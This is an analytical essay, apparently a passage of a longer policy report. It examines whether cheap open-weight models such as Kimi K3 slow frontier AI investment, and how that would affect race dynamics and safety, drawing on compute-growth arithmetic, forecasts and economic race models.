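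Officials had also been helping Nvidia sell to China. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Still, a government concerned only with keeping the lead would hardly have approved the sales. By December, members of both parties wanted to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them remotely.

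The government can make it harder for labs to earn back their costs. In July two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating who could use the newest models, which OpenAI and Anthropic had previously decided themselves (ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official denied that it approves private releases. If officials do restrict access, a lab loses sales in the months when its lead is worth most, as Ball complained in June. The government's caution then costs the lab's investors money, and the government does not compensate them.

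### Why China allows open releases

Chinese companies' reasons for publishing their models partly determine how long closed labs will face strong free rivals. In his post on K3, Ball called open releases partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls" and partly the usual Chinese strategy of aggressive exports.

Chan agrees that the controls matter, though he doesn't think they fully explain the choice. He told Scientific American that Chinese labs talk about their shortage of computing power "all the time". A lab that can't serve everyone who wants its model can publish the weights so that other companies can serve the rest on their own hardware. The lab can still sell subscriptions and access. This account fits K3 well, since demand quickly exceeded Moonshot's capacity.

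The Chinese government has its own reasons to approve of open-weight models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for preventing "new historical injustice in AI". Free models win goodwill in poorer countries, and companies that build on them may come to depend on Chinese technology. American critics of China fear that Beijing wants this dependence in the United States too.

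Some go further and suspect a plan to weaken American labs by ruining their returns. This would make sense for a state but not for a company like Moonshot, which could never recover the cost by raising prices. A government might accept the loss in order to slow frontier AI development in America. Chinese officials will tolerate losses in an industry they care about, as they did when state credit kept solar factories running.

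But China's recent policy gives this theory little support. In early July, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Such limits would have relieved the price pressure on American labs. In October, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of very large or leading models. One threshold was 2 trillion parameters, which K3 exceeds. The ministry said it aimed to prevent misuse and keep the technology controllable (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*).

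The draft is lenient toward open releases. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, and companies that publish new models could get automatic licences. The state-run Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* likens the automatic licences to "immediate approval upon filing". Companies wouldn't need a licence to sell access to a model through an app or website.

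These rules were still a proposal at the start of December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required exporters to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), warns companies not to treat the easier terms for open source as already in force.

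Most plausibly, companies publish for commercial reasons, and the state approves while giving itself the power to stop them. Officials could later make the automatic licence harder to get, and might do so if a Chinese lab took the lead, since publishing its model would then give that lead away. American restrictions keep Chinese labs short of computing power, which gives them more reason to publish the models they have but also makes it harder for them to train models worth publishing.

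### Whether the state would end up providing AI

Ball expected that if open models dominated, the state would end up supplying AI as "digital public infrastructure", an outcome he called "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape". He reasoned that only a government would pay for training if nobody could charge enough to cover its cost.

Stout objects that AI becoming a commodity would not amount to communism. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published weights fit that definition, but so does open-source software, which private companies and volunteers supply. Stout also cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks that whether AI is a commodity depends on the task. American labs could therefore still compete by being cheaper, more efficient or better suited to particular work.

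Stout is right that a public good doesn't have to come from the state, but his Linux example is less convincing. Many companies can each pay for a small piece of Linux, while a training run needs one large payment in advance. But Ball's prediction also requires every other private funder to withdraw, including investors betting on AGI and companies such as Nvidia that profit when models are cheap. At the end of 2026 Anthropic had just raised $118 billion, so Ball's prediction was still some way from coming true.

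The security motive also fits badly with his picture of public infrastructure. A government that pays for a frontier model to stay ahead of its rivals has a strong reason not to publish it. China's draft already includes an outright export ban on models trained on the state's most sensitive data, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A state-funded lab might offer citizens access, but it would probably keep its best work secret.

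Such a programme could move faster than private labs. It wouldn't have to wait for customers or persuade investors, and it could give training priority over other uses of chips and electricity. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb less than three years after the army took it over, but Apollo took eight years from President Kennedy's speech to the first landing. Both programmes also had a goal that everyone could recognise when they reached it. People disagree about what would count as completing an AI programme, so its budget would be open to argument every year. The Democrats who won Congress in November have so far promised mostly investigations and closer oversight of AI companies.

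Public funding could also slow the race by ending competition at home. Labs that now release models early to keep ahead of one another would have less reason to hurry if they worked for the same government. In Gan's theory, labs that follow a rule chosen for their joint benefit take nearly four times as long as labs that race. But a national programme would remove only domestic rivals. If the government believed another country was a few months behind, it might push the programme harder than any investor would. Strong open models make it more likely that another country is that close.

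## How much less spending would slow progress, and at what cost to safety

A cut in AI spending slows frontier progress only if it reduces the work that makes models more capable. Premise 4 is that less spending slows growth in capability, and premise 5 is that slower growth makes the race safer. The size of both effects depends on what the labs cut and who else can keep up.

### Chips for customers and chips for research

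Cheap models can raise total spending on inference while spending on training shrinks, because closed labs get little of the extra money if customers run open models. Inference and training also compete for hardware. In Gan's theory, a lab divides a single stock of chips among customers, capability research and safety research. Lambert notes that until demand for Kimi K3 outran Moonshot's capacity, Chinese labs could put more of their computing into training because they had far fewer customers to serve than American labs. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of that demand, which leaves Moonshot more chips for research.

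Open models could slow a closed lab without reducing its budget, by raising the rent it pays for chips. If hosts of open models want so many chips that rents rise from $2 an hour to $4, a lab with $10 billion for research gets 2.5 billion chip-hours instead of 5 billion. Long contracts delay this effect, and higher rents eventually encourage suppliers to make more chips. Open models can also speed up a lab, if it loses customers to them and uses the idle chips for research.

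Chips are not perfectly interchangeable between training and inference. The largest initial training runs need huge numbers of chips linked by fast networks, while inference can run on smaller groups at many sites. Some chips are designed only for inference. But labs now do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Generating those attempts is inference, so hardware built to serve customers is more useful for training than it used to be.

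A lab could cut its research budget without shrinking its next flagship model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A lab with that split could cut its research computing by a fifth by running fewer experiments. The flagship would still arrive on time, but later models would be weaker because the lab had tested fewer ideas.

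### Turning a cut into months

The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate it doubles roughly every five months, so a lab whose computing is suddenly halved falls five months behind where it would have been (log 2 ÷ log 5 = 0.43 years). If growth then continues as before, the gap stays the same. A 10% cut causes a delay of just over three weeks, and a 75% cut about ten months.

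The longer slower growth lasts, the further behind a lab falls. If its computing grows fivefold a year, a lab has 25 times today's amount after two years. With threefold growth, it takes 2.93 years to reach that level, a delay of about 11 months. The delay is about 22 months for the level that fivefold growth would reach in four years. But a drop to threefold growth is a severe cut, since after two years the lab has nine times today's computing instead of 25, or 64% less.

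These calculations assume that capability depends only on the computing used in training, that a cut in spending reduces computing by the same proportion, and that the cut falls on the leading lab. If open models shrank only the second lab's budget, the frontier would not slow unless the leading lab reduced its own effort.

Better algorithms also improve models by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about sixfold. If this progress continued regardless of how much the labs spent, it would offset part of any spending cut.

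| Yearly gain from algorithms | Delay from halving computing | Delay in reaching the level due in two years, if computing grows threefold instead of fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 3-fold | 3.1 months | 5.6 months |
| 6-fold | 2.4 months | 4.2 months |
| 60-fold | 1.5 months | 2.4 months |

Algorithmic progress would probably slow if spending fell, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If it slowed by the same proportion as the growth of computing, the delay in the last column would be 11.2 months in every row. In the 3-fold row, a lasting halving of spending would cause a delay of about three months at first, which would approach five months as the missing experiments began to slow algorithmic progress.

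Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-scale training but only 1.5-fold for small models. Some new methods evidently help mainly in large runs, so a lab that can't afford larger runs gets less from the same ideas. This suggests the real delays are closer to those in the top row than fast algorithmic progress alone would imply.

Gan's theory gives a smaller delay from a halving than the top row does. Like *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same equations, it assumes that a lab must quadruple its research computing to double its pace. If the labs in Gan's example halve the share of computing they give to research, from 50% to 25%, they take 22.1 months instead of 18 to reach AI that surpasses human scientists. To add a year, they would have to cut the share to 7.7%, a reduction of about 85%. If returns to computing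 diminish this fast, open models would have to eliminate most of the labs' research budgets to delay this AI by a year.

### Forecasts with slower growth in computing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to connect computing power to what models can do, using a measure called the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months.

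They assume that the horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research computing had grown at steady rates. Together these assumptions and facts imply a simple rule:

growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of research computing

Here c is a constant, and the growth rates are logarithmic. If growth in computing slowed from fivefold to threefold, its growth rate would fall by about a third, and the horizon would double every ten months instead of every seven. After two years the horizon would be about five times its starting length, instead of 11 times.

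Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. A model that could do a month's work with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than under the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

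As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms were the same but the amount of computing varied. The horizon rose with computing roughly in line with the rule, though two families are not much evidence and the gains may flatten for larger models. When they assumed diminishing returns, the delay that a slowdown would cause in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Including human researchers changed little, since halving the growth rate of computing then cut the horizon's growth rate by about 45% instead of 50%.

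The forecast is from November 2025, so its dates matter less than the proportionality, which depends on computing remaining the bottleneck. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an earlier paper on the METR measure, predicted that limits on computing would slow the horizon's growth only somewhat, because labs would invest more in algorithms. It also predicted that AI would take over much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

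Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI cannot speed up its own improvement without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues examine whether it could, and estimate that progress would sustain itself if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think this figure has been rising. Above the 15% threshold, a lab could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, so a funding cut would matter much less.

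Below the threshold, money matters more. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which labs spend on chips to make better models. A cheap open rival weakens this loop by reducing the revenue from each improvement. Labs would then lose some growth every year rather than just once, as in the threefold example.

In the July 2026 debate, *Moonshot's Red Queen* doubted that K3 would slow the labs much. It called the idea that K3 would displace frontier models unfounded, because K3 was slow and weaker at hard reasoning, and because OpenAI and Anthropic had better models that they had not yet released. The arithmetic supports this guess if K3 was a single shock, since cutting frontier training by a tenth would have set the leader back about three weeks. A succession of such models that kept lowering the growth of training budgets would slow the labs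 more.

### A slower leader in a closer race

Open releases reduce what the leading developer earns, but other developers also learn from them, so the race can become closer while the leader slows down. Moonshot attributes K3's roughly 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency over K2 to changes in architecture, data and training methods. Lambert traces one of the architectural ideas to academic work published in late 2024, and related designs have since appeared in Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron. For a lab with none of K3's improvements, a 2.5-fold gain would equal nearly seven months of growth in computing.

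Leading labs probably learn less from open releases than their followers do. Mowshowitz reprints Gavin Leech's guess that only a tenth of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from innovations that Western frontier models lacked. Lambert says that catching up costs less than inventing the next advance. An open release may therefore save followers a lot of money but save leaders almost none.

Access to a model's weights doesn't by itself make someone a competitor to the frontier labs. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls in *Open Questions On Open Weights* objecting to OpenAI's original plan to publish its work. In 2016 he expected AI to consist of algorithms that would let anyone who had them become a frontier lab. Today people can use a published model but can't improve on it as a frontier lab could, because they lack the computing power. Open weights lower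 the cost of entry mainly for companies that already have many chips.

Labs that depend on copying the leader also slow down when the leader does. Mowshowitz thinks Chinese labs deliberately follow American ones, and would find it difficult and expensive to take the lead even if American labs paused. If he is right, slower progress at the frontier might narrow the gap without Chinese labs taking the lead.

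In most economic models, a more crowded race is more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this also raises the risk depends on which side of a critical size the market is on. Beyond that size, firms race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. Open models could therefore slow the race by taking money away from each lab and speed it up by adding labs.

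In Gan's illustrative example, two competing labs put 11% of their computing into capability research and finish in 27.7 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50% and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance. Four labs put in 95% and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81% chance. Adding a fourth serious competitor therefore shortens the time by almost as much as halving research lengthens it. These results assume that every lab brings its own chips, and Gan sets the 75% figure in advance. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

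In this theory, a developer several months behind can still be a serious competitor. Under Gan's settings, a lab six months behind a single rival has about a 39% chance of winning the commercial prize.

People who are losing may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that pattern among human participants, but the race was short and artificial, and the effect was found in exploratory analysis rather than predicted. A close race can also encourage caution. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms both pause when their capabilities are only slightly beyond what is safe, because each knows that the other will race if it doesn't. Both race when their capabilities are far beyond that level. Such a mutual threat is harder to sustain when many developers are close behind and some have made no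 commitments.

### What a delay is worth

In Gan's theory, a coordinated 12-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, because safety research continues in the meantime. If nobody learned anything about safety during the delay, it would raise the risk, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems.

A lab that is short of money might cut its safety research too. Gan assumes that half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated computing, so in Gan's settings, halving the computing for safety slows that learning by only about 15%. A lab could also dismiss its safety researchers. An open rival reduces the money available for both safety and capabilities research, so the delay it causes could do less for safety than a planned delay of the same length.

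The public may also get less warning of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a closed lab would reach one in January and an open model would match it in July. If cheap open models delay the closed lab by five months but shorten the lag from six months to four, the lab reaches the capability in June and the public gets it in October. That is three months later than it would have been, but people have four months to prepare after the capability first appears instead of six. Someone who mainly fears losing control of the leading system should welcome this change, but for someone who mainly fears criminals, the three-month delay comes with a third less time to build defences against a known danger.

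Labs already use such lead time. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to organisations that maintain important software. *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that restricting access for two months made sense when open models were at least six months behind. If criminals will soon have the same capability, restricting it may mostly hold back defenders. K3 hadn't matched Mythos, but Mowshowitz expected an open model to do so by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government intervened.

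### Open models as a deliberate brake

Anyone who took up Joshua Achiam's suggestion and used cheap open models to slow frontier AI progress would have to compare that approach with the slowdown some lab leaders have since asked for.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments and rivals to restrain everyone.

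Such an agreement could limit capability research and leave safety research and customer service alone. Open models instead reduce revenue, and each lab then decides what to cut. Newcomers and labs that depend on model sales are hurt before Google or Meta, and a government programme may not be affected at all. In Gan's theory, if one of three labs slows to the pace of a common rule, the other two reduce research only from 50% of their computing to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Open models could reduce risk about as little if they slowed only the lab with the weakest finances.

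Nobody can recall published weights, whereas governments can tighten or lift an agreement. A bill introduced in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. Mowshowitz points out that an open-weight model cannot have such a switch. Although the weights remain available, the economic pressure from a release fades as the model becomes obsolete. To maintain that pressure, a sponsor would have to publish a new model near the frontier every few months. This would require a lab capable of training such models, which would add a competitor to the race the sponsor wanted to slow.

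Every release would also carry a risk of misuse. Mowshowitz put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2%. Six releases over three years at 2% each would give an 11% chance of at least one serious mistake, and the risk would probably rise as the models improved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how well safeguards for open models will work, and that companies have little incentive to develop strong ones.

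Lambert thinks the present dangers are exaggerated. He thinks even publishing Mythos in July would have done relatively minor harm, though he doesn't expect the same to be true of far stronger models. Alexander is neutral about open weights, and he considers misuse and users' independence from large companies rather than investment. He expects governments to ban open weights after the first serious incident, and he thinks early attacks will probably be small enough that a ban would still come in time. He concedes that the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban would also stop open-weight models from slowing frontier investment, just when AI had become more dangerous.

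The weakness of an agreed slowdown is that someone has to negotiate and enforce it. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, and Gan's theory predicts that it won't slow the race. Limits on computing also weaken over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the computing to train an equally dangerous model. *The Closing Window* warns that such training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. Open releases make this worse by spreading efficient methods, so using them to slow progress now could make a later agreement harder to enforce.

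Mowshowitz thinks that requiring every frontier lab to publish its models would probably slow progress, because the loss of financial reward would outweigh the help to followers. Labs can now profit from a lead for several months, but under that rule they could no longer earn much from one. Governments would have to impose the rule on all the leading labs, which would take much the same agreement as directly limiting the speed of AI development. The rule would also make the most dangerous models available to everyone.
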